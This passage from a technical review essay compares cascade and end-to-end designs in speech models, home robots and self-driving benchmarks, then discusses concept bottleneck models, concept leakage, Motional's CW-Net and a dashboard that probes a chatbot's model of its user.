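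By contrast, Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the three word-based tasks, and matching the language model hardly raised it. On sarcasm, κ was 0.05, or almost no agreement beyond chance. But Qwen2-Audio identified sarcasm only 52.8% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, so its method was different from the cascade's but no better. Both models are end-to-end by any usual definition, but only one works much like a cascade.

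Direct access to the sound did not help Ultravox or Qwen2-Audio recognise emotion. Ultravox got 39.8% right and Qwen2-Audio 43.6%, while a cascade with Qwen2.5, which received only the words, got 51.8%. The language models are not matched here, so the design may not be the cause. The best evidence that tone can help comes from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 68.1% on sarcasm, compared with 60.0% for the same cascade. Gemini's internal language model is not public, so nobody outside Google can build the matched cascade that would confirm this.

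### Looking for a transcript inside the network

Billa then examined the internal activity of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. One method, the logit lens, uses the model's own output stage to convert the activity at a middle layer into words. In the early layers of Ultravox, this produced nothing recognisable. By the last layer tested, 34% of the words and word pieces it produced appeared in the true transcript. For a recording that mentioned "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the method gave "the House of Commons in July". At Qwen2-Audio's best layer, the figure was 23%, and the output was fragments of several languages.

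Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama to test whether it could account for Ultravox's answers. The copy agreed with Ultravox at κ = 0.94 on news topics, but only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on common sense. A few garbled keywords are enough to identify a story about football, but a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. On sentiment and common sense, Ultravox must be using more information than the logit lens can recover.

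Billa then tested causation by identifying the directions in the network's internal activity that carried information about the words and removing them at nine layers while the model was running. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task for both models. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 4 points on news and 1.5 on sentiment. Billa concludes that the models depend on an internal form of text.

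That is probably right, but the test is less decisive than it looks. Random guessing would get a quarter of the news topics and half of the reviews right, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. The removal also continued while the model was writing its answer, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write as well as its record of the speech. Even the random removal lowered Ultravox's score by 12 points on common sense and 22 on emotion.

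Probes could still read loudness, and to a lesser extent pitch, from the last layers of both models. When Billa removed those two properties from Ultravox, its accuracy on emotion fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%. Qwen2-Audio's fell by 18 points, so it may make some use of tone, although Billa warns that random removal also lowered emotion scores. Billa thinks the models keep the tone but little in their training has required them to use it, and that changing the training would help more than changing the architecture. If so, a speech model can miss the annoyance in a user's "fine" just as a cascade does, even though it still holds the information about tone.

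### Two opposite results in noise

Billa also mixed other voices into the recordings for the word-based tasks. At 0 decibels, where these voices are as loud as the speaker, the cascade with the large Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points. The speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common sense. On sentiment, Gemini led this cascade by 2.0 points in quiet but trailed it by 5.6 points in the noise. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller losses to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. If so, the advantage comes from one well-trained part and not from cascades in general.

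A second study found the reverse. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested systems that turn spoken home-assistant commands into structured outputs, such as a function call with its settings. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model, with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, using versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then trained both designs on the same written commands paired with the correct outputs, with no recordings at this stage.

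When given the correct written text, the two 7-billion-parameter systems identified the intent about equally often (91.6% and 91.2% on the dataset with the most varied requests). Their language halves were therefore about equally good at this task, so most of any gap on spoken commands must come from how each system handled the sound.

| Task, 7-billion-parameter systems | Direct, quiet | Cascade, quiet | Direct, 0 dB | Cascade, 0 dB |
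|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple home commands, everything correct | 99.3 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 60.2 |
| Varied requests, correct intent | 86.0 | 82.0 | 33.3 | 26.1 |
| Varied requests, exact values (F1 score) | 65.1 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 20.7 |
| Function calls for a company's product | 90.2 | 89.7 | 55.3 | 44.8 |

In two examples, transcription errors caused the cascade to fail where the speech model succeeded. In moderate babble, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model produced a command to deactivate an object called "feet". Whisper also transcribed a question about rain on Monday as "Is it going straight on Monday?", which the language model treated as a question about transport.

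The speech model made a different kind of error. When a user asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request perfectly, but the speech model identified the type of request correctly and gave the genre as rock. It was also weak on exact values more generally. Among the smaller systems, the cascade scored higher on them at the three highest noise levels, by less than half a point each time.

The transcriber's error is also easier to trace. Anyone who reads "Feet down" in a log knows that the transcriber failed. When the speech model produces a request for rock, a developer has no earlier output to check and can't easily tell whether the model misrecognized the word or recognized it and then wrote something else.

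The two studies disagree even though both used the large version of Whisper and took their babble from the same collection of recordings. At 0 decibels, Billa's cascade lost at most 4.2 points, whereas the cascade of Choi and colleagues lost 56 points on intent. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Billa used news items read by a synthetic voice, which contain several clues to their topic, while a two-word command needs both words to be understood. The speech models also differed, and Qwen2.5-Omni is newer than Qwen2-Audio. Choi and colleagues tested only one family of models and trained each system once, so the advantage they found for direct speech models may not extend to other families.

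They also disagree about speed. Billa recommends cascades for word-based tasks partly because of their lower latency. But Choi and colleagues measured 0.88 seconds per command for the 7-billion-parameter speech model and 1.11 for the cascade, which has to finish the transcript before it can start on the answer.

### Robots in six real homes

Robots face a different context shift when they move from a simulator, where training is much cheaper, to people's homes. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this shift in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. They tested three systems on a small wheeled robot in six homes it had never been in, making 60 attempts with each system. In each attempt, they told the robot to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object after no more than 200 steps and 20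 collisions.

The classical system labels the objects in the camera image and marks them on an overhead map of the home. It then keeps heading for the nearest unexplored area until the right object appears. The modular learning system uses the same kind of map, but a network trained in simulation chooses where to look next. The end-to-end system has no map, and its network takes colour images, depth readings and object labels and outputs the next movement.

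| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end row combines two networks. The one that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten attempts in the first real home, so Gervet and colleagues tried three variants and took the most successful one to all six homes. That variant scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes. In the first home, the ranking of the four networks was nearly the reverse of their ranking in simulation. Modular learning's 10-point lead over the classical system amounts to six attempts out of 60 and could easily be luck.

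Gervet and colleagues attribute the result to the inputs each network receives. The end-to-end network works directly on images, and simulated rooms don't look like real ones. In the modular system, the network that chooses where to explore receives only a map, on which a couch looks the same in simulation and in reality. They tested the part of this explanation about images on object-labelling networks. One trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard measure of accuracy in simulation, but only 0.10 on real images.

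The training was not matched, however. The object labeller in the two map-based systems had learned from real photographs. The end-to-end network tested in the homes received labels from the same labeller, but it had learned to process colour images entirely in simulation. A sceptic could therefore attribute the map-based systems' better results mainly to training on real photographs rather than to the map.

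I think the sceptic would be only half right, because the map made the real pictures easy to use. The team could replace the labeller in front of the map without retraining anything else, whereas changing the labeller in the end-to-end system meant training a new network. A fairer test would have included an end-to-end network that received only the labelled images and no colour. Gervet and colleagues mention that they did not try this.

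The map also helped the team diagnose failures. The modular learning system failed six times, and five of the failures came from the depth sensor. For example, noise in its readings closed off a doorway on the map, and a mirror caused a second bed to appear there. When the end-to-end robot failed, it often had the object in view but drove on, or kept returning to the same places. The team could describe this behaviour but could not trace it to a specific component. Their only remedy was to make the training conditions more like the real ones.

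The 23% comes from a 2022 experiment and is not an estimate for robots trained on real-world recordings. Gervet and colleagues suggested such training as one way around the problem, but thought it hard to do for mobile robots, which need constant supervision. The experiment varied only the homes and the target objects, so it did not test how the designs would cope with a reworded instruction or with furniture moved since the robot's last visit.

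### Driving in a new town

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early comparison in driving, has a less clear-cut result. It introduced a driving simulator and used it to test a modular system against two end-to-end networks. The modular system labelled the road, lane markings and obstacles in the camera image, planned a path with hand-written rules and steered along it. One end-to-end network learned by imitating human drivers, and the other learned by trial and error. All three received directions such as "turn left at the next junction" from a separate route planner.

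The table gives the percentage of trips through traffic that the modular system and the imitation network completed.

| Conditions | Modular | End-to-end (imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77 | 83 |
| New weather | 89 | 82 |
| New town | 24 | 38 |
| New town and new weather | 44 | 42 |

Neither design handled change better overall. New weather did little harm to either, but a new town cut the success of both by more than half. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. The end-to-end network that learned by trial and error completed only 7% of the trips even in familiar conditions. The gap between the two end-to-end networks was therefore far larger than the gap between the better one and the modular system.

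The designs failed in different ways. The modular system tended to work well or not at all, because its planner could not work when the first stage failed to find the road. This was most obvious on the easiest task, driving straight along an empty street. In a new town with new weather, the modular system completed 50% of these trips and the imitation network 80%.

A trip counted as completed even if the car had hit something on the way. In the training town, the imitation network drove an average of 3.3 kilometres between collisions with other cars, compared with 16.4 for the modular system. But the imitation network was better at staying out of the oncoming lane, averaging 33.4 kilometres between lapses, compared with 10.2 for the modular system. A ranking based mostly on collisions would therefore differ from one based only on the table.

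Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this a controlled comparison. The routes and conditions were the same for every system, but the training differed. The modular system's main network learned from 2,500 labelled images, and its planner used hand-written rules. The imitation network learned from 14 hours of human driving. It isn't obvious what equal training would mean here, since a network learns different things from a labelled image than from a minute of driving.

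### Tests in which the car's own errors count

Within a few years, a network trained by imitation completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, and researchers moved on to harder tests and became stricter about how they tested. In an open-loop test, the system plans a path through a recorded scene, and the score depends on how closely the plan matches what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as the system commands, so a small steering error changes what the cameras see next. *DriveE2E* (2025) applied both kinds of test to five end-to-end models and found that the rankings agreed only partly. UniAD did best in the closed loop, completing 47% of its routes.

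Bench2Drive is a widely used closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult situation. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight published systems on it in *Comfortably Stuck*. UniAD came last, completing 11% of the routes, and TFv6, a newer end-to-end model, completed 86%. PDM-Lite did best with 91%. It drives by hand-written rules, but it gets the exact position of everything around it from the simulator, so its score shows what is achievable but isn't a fair comparison with the others.

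UniAD's low score is especially relevant because UniAD consists of jointly trained modules with readable outputs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues traced its earlier, higher scores to the controller that Bench2Drive supplies to turn a model's planned path into steering. Under certain conditions, the controller steered towards the next marker on the route instead of following the planned path. In some scenarios, this happened in more than half of all frames.

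They switched this behaviour off on a subset of ten routes. UniAD's driving score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route. The score of VAD, a similar model, barely changed (52.4 and 52.5). For comparison, a car that did not use its cameras, kept a constant speed and steered from marker to marker scored 48.6.

There was also an accidental context shift in the test. During training, the next marker was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in UniAD's test it was typically 65 metres ahead. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD recognised other road users and predicted their movements well, but its planner made little use of this information. They suggest this may explain its poor driving. It would also mean that UniAD's list of detected cars can be accurate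 without being causally faithful.

Even the comfort score was misleading. Across the eight systems, it correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. UniAD and VAD, which were stationary for nearly half the time, got the highest scores.

Current scores are better evidence of progress among end-to-end systems than of whether modular or end-to-end designs work better. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a network that outputs steering and braking directly, without a planned path that people could inspect. It completed 55% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 26% for the best earlier network of that type in the paper's comparison. TFv6 plans a path and does better, but it also has a laser scanner.

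None of the eight systems Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran was a separately trained modular system working from cameras. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* nevertheless states that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems by 2024–2025. That may well be true of commercial cars, but the companies it discusses use different sensors and training data, so their results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the design.

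### Changing one thing on the route

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) isolated the effect of a context shift more carefully. They built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The two routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a situation like those in the training data and the other contains an altered version, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign. Across seven learned systems, the share of routes completed was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones.

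| System | What it receives | Familiar routes completed | Altered routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo (uses a language model) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned planner) | True positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | True positions of objects | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 is the most informative of these because it shows what happens when perception in a modular system works perfectly. The simulator supplies the positions of all objects, so the model never has to recognise anything, yet it lost more than TransFuser++. On one construction site it depended on the traffic cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed them and left the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0, although its input still included the sign's exact position.

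This limits what we can conclude from the robots in real homes. There, the map protected the exploring network because the change was in how things looked, and the map leaves out appearance. The altered routes often changed which objects were present and how they were arranged. An accurate list of objects passes that change on to the planner, so a planner that has learned a habit such as "cones mean change lanes" will still fail.

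The rule-based system's performance hardly dropped, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, partly to check that every route was solvable. The result is therefore not evidence that rules cope better with surprises, though it does show that engineers can add a missing case to the rules once they know what it is.

The failures also bear on whether a system's readable outputs reflect what causes its driving. On a road completely blocked by vehicles, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. In another scenario, its output showed a badly parked car at the usual angle, but it sometimes steered around the car successfully. When pedestrians were walking in its lane, SimLingo, which can describe its driving in words, often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. It collided with the pedestrians in 87%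 of those runs. A supervisor who relied on these outputs would have been reassured on the blocked road and misinformed about the parked car and the pedestrians.

The four strongest learned systems also failed when the researchers put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. Their combined scores fell from around 100 to 0. TransFuser++ has a laser scanner, which should have made the wall easy to detect whatever was printed on it. The four systems coped fairly well when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, and their combined scores fell by 7.2% on average.

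The pairs show how much each system loses but not why one loses more than another, because Gerstenecker and colleagues mostly used the published versions of the seven systems, which differ in sensors, training data and pretraining. SimLingo builds on a model pretrained on images and text, yet it lost more than TransFuser++, so broad pretraining does not guarantee protection against this kind of shift.

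### Putting a checker around the network

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an attempt to repair such failures without retraining the driving network. A separate detector builds its own description of the scene, and fixed rules check each planned path against it. If the rules reject every plan, a large vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on the left, and the rules check that too.

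Adding the checker to an end-to-end network called SparseDriveV2 raised the share of completed routes in Fail2Drive from 74.0% to 85.7% on the familiar versions and from 52.7% to 81.0% on the altered ones. The comparison isn't matched, because the checker also adds a laser scanner, extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles, and the large model Claude Opus 5. Its main detector comes from another driving system, BridgeDrive, which completes 85.0% of all the routes by itself, slightly more than the 83.4% that SparseDriveV2 completes with all the added parts.

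The result for BridgeDrive is therefore better evidence, because the checker uses a detector that the system already had, although the extra detectors and the large model are still new to it. Adding the checker raised BridgeDrive's result from 75.0% to 85.3% on the altered routes, but only from 95.0% to 95.3% on the familiar ones.

The researchers also added the parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. The rules alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but completed routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car could only stop when it rejected a bad plan and had no alternative. The improved description of the scene raised completion to 74.0%, and the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4%. Collisions rose to 0.145 per route, since a car that tries to get past an obstacle will sometimes hit it. The large model also takes seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre, which is a long delay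 if the car is still moving.

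## Experiments that add readable parts to a learned system

On the blocked road in Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed, so its readable output did not control its plan. Researchers have tried two ways to get a more reliable readout from a learned system. One builds named concepts into the network and makes every decision pass through them. The other leaves the network unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier, to read its internal activity.

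### Sending the decision through named concepts

A concept layer divides a network into two stages. The first stage, g, turns the raw input x into one value for each named concept. The second stage, f, receives only those values and computes the answer, f(g(x)).

The idea is older than deep learning, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple recipe for applying it to almost any network. The developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept. Training then penalizes any difference between a unit's value and the label that people gave for its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training examples, but not when the model is used.

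Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. The network graded the severity of arthritis in the x-rays using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. It classified the birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and rerun the decision. Suppose the first stage marks a bone spur as present, but the radiologist sees that it is only an artefact in the image. She changes that one value, and the second stage recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard end-to-end network. The correction changes only the model's description of the patient, so correcting the value for "swelling" can improve the grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

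They compared three ways of training the two stages with two networks that had no concept layer.

| Training | Arthritis grade, typical error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Stages trained separately, the second on true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| First stage trained first, the second on its predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard end-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
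| End-to-end network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The concept layer did not increase error on the x-rays, but on the birds it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error compared with the standard network. The network that predicted concepts as a side task made the fewest errors on birds, but correcting its concepts would not change its answer, because it doesn't compute its answer from them.

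Joint training closed most of the gap on birds because it lets the network adjust the concepts to suit the final answer, which is also a reason to be suspicious of those concepts. The bird labels allowed another shortcut. Individual labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members had. A crow photographed with its wings out of sight still counted as having black wings. A network could therefore do well by recognising the crow first and inferring its wing colour from that, the reverse of the intended order.

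*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

### How a correct label can carry extra information

This problem, in which concept values carry information beyond what their names describe, is usually called concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers.

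In a simplified version with invented numbers, half of the tumours are high grade, half of the cancers have spread, and the two are unrelated. Intensive treatment is right if either is true. The network has a single concept unit, for "high grade", and the images contain faint signs of spread.

| Tumour grade | Has it spread? | Value of the "high grade" unit | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes or no | 0.95 | Intensive |
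| Low | Yes | 0.30 | Intensive |
| Low | No | 0.05 | Standard |

Reading values above 0.5 as "high grade" gives the correct grade every time. But the second stage can also choose the right treatment every time, by recommending intensive treatment whenever the value is above 0.2, even though grade alone doesn't determine the right treatment. The true grade has 0.31 bits of mutual information with the right treatment, while the unit's value has 0.81 bits, enough to determine it completely, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

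Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a value of 0.30, agrees that the tumour is low grade and sets the value to 0 to confirm it. This accidentally erases the information about spread, so the recommendation switches from intensive to standard treatment even though she has not corrected any mistake.

Parisini and colleagues produced the same effect in trained networks. The task had two concepts, and the right answer was "yes" if either was present. When the penalty for wrong concepts was weak, the values of the first concept's unit followed the final answer more closely than the concept itself. The researchers measured leakage by how much more information a concept's value carries about the answer than its true label does. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts. Both scores predicted well how a model's performance changed when people corrected its concepts.

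Ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people in photographs as male or female and improves its score by encoding the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". That value can still correctly indicate who is young.

### Removing leakage or training around it

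Developers can reliably prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before the second stage receives it. In the biopsy example, 0.30 and 0.05 would both become 0, so the second stage would no longer receive the signs of spread. Because the concept list is incomplete, a quarter of the patients would then no longer get the correct treatment.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so some leakage is worth having. He reduced the list for the bird photographs to 22 concepts. A network designed to leak very little identified 47.6% of the birds. A second network, which had 500 units with no assigned meaning in addition to the 22 concepts, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the first.

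In earlier networks of this kind, correcting a concept often had no effect on the answer, because the second stage could get the information it needed from the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for any error that remains in the answer when all the concepts are set to their true values. The network can reduce this penalty most simply by taking the named concepts from their own units and using the other units for everything else. With the penalty, the accuracy of the 500-unit network rose as he corrected its concepts.

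He also compared the five concepts each network weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the leaky network shared 4.3 of the five with the low-leakage network, while two low-leakage networks trained from different starting points shared 4.5. Without the additional penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that a network can leak and still respond sensibly to correction. It is weaker evidence that a person can understand the network's decisions, since about 26 percentage points of its accuracy depend on units that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a network with rounded concepts, because its answer, even a bad one, follows entirely from the displayed values. But that network is usually wrong, while the leaky one is usually right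 for reasons that are partly hidden.

One objection is that leakage may make corrections much less effective after a context shift. He accepts this as a legitimate concern but does not try to answer it. A driver or doctor is most likely to need the corrections after such a shift.

Other recent work tries to detect or prevent leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers give each training image the concept labels of another image and retrain the network. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but no longer carry any information about the image or the answer, so a network that still answers well must be getting its information through leakage. The paper's own model, which represents how concepts depend on each other, showed no leakage in this test or a second one. An older model that uses no human concept labels leaked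 strongly through its continuous values.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept layer scored 0.052 for leaked information about the answer, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer directly from the image, so its concepts have no influence on the result. A leakage score is therefore useful only together with a check that changing the concepts changes the answer.

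### A concept layer in a self-driving car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put a concept layer into a real car. The team came from MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

The car's planner was a learned network. It received a list of surrounding objects that other parts of the car had already detected, rather than camera images. It gave each possible path a score, called a reward, and chose the path with the highest score.

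Kenny and colleagues froze this planner, leaving its learned connections unchanged, and replaced only the final reward layer. The replacement, a concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), first computes values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer then uses those values to score the paths. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data contained 130 million scenes with labelled concepts. The team also trained the replacement to imitate the original planner's decisions.

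The new planner made the same choice as the original 94–95% of the time. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that their driving performance differed by less than 1%. The two figures are compatible because several paths are often about equally good, but they only compare the planners' behavior. The new planner is built so that the concepts explain its choices. The same concepts explain the original's choices only if the new planner has also reproduced the original's reasons.

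Motional tested the system with a safety driver at the wheel, using an experimental planner with known gaps. In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training.

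The team proved the driver wrong by removing the cone, which they could have done without CW-Net. The display gave them a specific alternative explanation to investigate. A concept layer also lets researchers test such an explanation more directly, by setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking whether the planner's output changes to driving on.

In another case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. The car used the design with one network and an independent checker, and the checker concealed the planner's fault by stopping the car every time.

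Accounts of the cause differ. MIT News reports that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the paper explains more exactly that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. An engineer who checked which types of object the planner accepted would have found this gap without a concept layer. The safety driver had no such list to check, so the low value was a useful warning.

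The preprint's case involving parked cars is weaker evidence because it used a variant of CW-Net that displayed its concepts as a side output and did not use them in the driving decision, so the argument that the concepts must be causally faithful does not apply.

### Are the concepts what their names say?

In the preprint, the concept predictions have an accuracy of 54% and a precision of 23%, so when CW-Net reported a concept, the concept was present less than a quarter of the time. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results of the published version also show errors in classifying concepts.

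This is consistent with the claim of causal faithfulness, because if the new reward layer acts on a false "stopped vehicle" value, that value is why the car stopped. But it makes the cases harder to interpret. The original planner may have represented a stopped vehicle that wasn't there, or the added layer may have misread the planner's activity. A low value for "close to cyclist" could mean that the planner had no information about the cyclist, or that the concept layer missed that information. Deciding between these explanations in the cyclist case required the later analysis.

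It is also suspicious that the concepts often failed to match their names yet were enough to reproduce about 19 in 20 of the planner's choices. Leakage would produce this pattern, because training the concept values to imitate the planner favors values that encode whatever information the planner used. Another possible explanation is that the errors were concentrated in concepts that rarely affect the choice of path. The leakage tests described above could distinguish between the two.

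In an online study for the preprint, 120 people judged what had caused the car's behaviour. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed much less with the driver's mistaken belief, with an average rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 for those who did not. However, Kenny and colleagues had chosen cases in which the driver was wrong, so anything that made people doubt the driver would have improved their scores. A fairer test would include cases in which the driver was right and the display was wrong, and a precision of 23% suggests that such cases would be easy to find.

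The published version reports human studies that are less open to this objection, because they measure how well people predict what the car will do. By The Rundown's account, one of them involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants in the analysis, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, so the comparison group also received information about the car. The explanations improved predictions in both studies, including for surprising events in the second. The second study used recordings of a person driving the car on public roads.

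This evidence does not establish that the display would prevent crashes. The safety drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen, and they would not be watching the cyclist while they read them.

### Probing a chatbot for its picture of the user

Unlike Koh's and Kenny's methods, a probe does not change the network, so it suits a model that somebody else has already trained. Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard and Google used probes to display a chatbot's user model, its internal representation of the person it is talking to (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024).

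The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta. The probes estimated the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. At each point in a conversation, a layer of the model holds 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the user is, for example, an adolescent.

To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play the users in 13,900 invented conversations. The probes identified the assigned attribute in 94% to 98% of the invented conversations held out from training. This is weaker evidence than a test with real users, because language models wrote the users' messages, and real adolescents, for example, may write differently. With real users,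 the dashboard was right 78% of the time after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may make little use of it, as Billa found with loudness and pitch in Ultravox. To test whether the chatbot's answers depend on its user model, Chen and colleagues shifted the chatbot's internal activity in the direction defined by a probe's weights. They did this in ten of the layers while the chatbot wrote its reply.

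They tested this on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question, for instance one with the user model pushed towards "female" and one with it pushed towards "male". GPT-4 then judged which answer was which.

They did this with two sets of probes. They trained the reading probes at the end of an added sentence, "I think the age of this user is", where the model is about to name the attribute, and the control probes at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer the request.

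| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: attribute identified | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: attribute identified | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: answers changed as intended | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: answers changed as intended | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes identified every attribute more accurately than the control probes but were worse at changing the answers, succeeding on about 105 of the 120 questions compared with about 117 for the control probes. The gap is modest, but a developer who chooses the probe with the highest reading accuracy may not get the one most closely tied to the model's behaviour.

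Some of the changes were hard to foresee. The chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights.

Experiments like this show that the chatbot's answers can depend on the attribute, but not how much they do in an ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues chose a push that worked well on trial questions, and it may be stronger than anything that arises when a user mentions a budget. Removing the information and checking whether the answers change would be a better way to measure how much they ordinarily depend on it. Pushing one attribute may also move others, because the model may not represent them independently, as the method assumes.

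### What people did with the dashboard

Chen and colleagues then connected the probes to an interface called TalkTuner. It shows the current estimate for each attribute, with a confidence level, next to the chat. The user can "pin" an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

Nineteen people used the system to ask for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. Sixteen of the participants were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates.

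Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after switching their gender to male. One woman who got better answers that way said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it".

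The dashboard was most useful for inspection when it was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour. Chen and colleagues observed several such cases. In one, a man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as female. An evaluation based only on the dashboard's accuracy about users would count these cases as failures. The imagined stopped vehicle in Motional's car may be another example of an output that was false about the world but accurate about the system.

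Averaged over all turns, the display was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study can't show whether the chatbot represented women less accurately or the probes were less accurate at reading those representations. With 11 women and eight men, the gap may also be partly chance.

Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (average rating 6.1 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.0). Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the user model was right about them. That is reasonable, but it isn't quite calibrated trust, because a chatbot that is right about a person's age can still be wrong about flights to Hawaii. Seven participants worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to watch the system make guesses about them. One pointed out that a poor user might have to tell the chatbot explicitly that they are poor to correct it.

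### Written reasoning as an intermediate output

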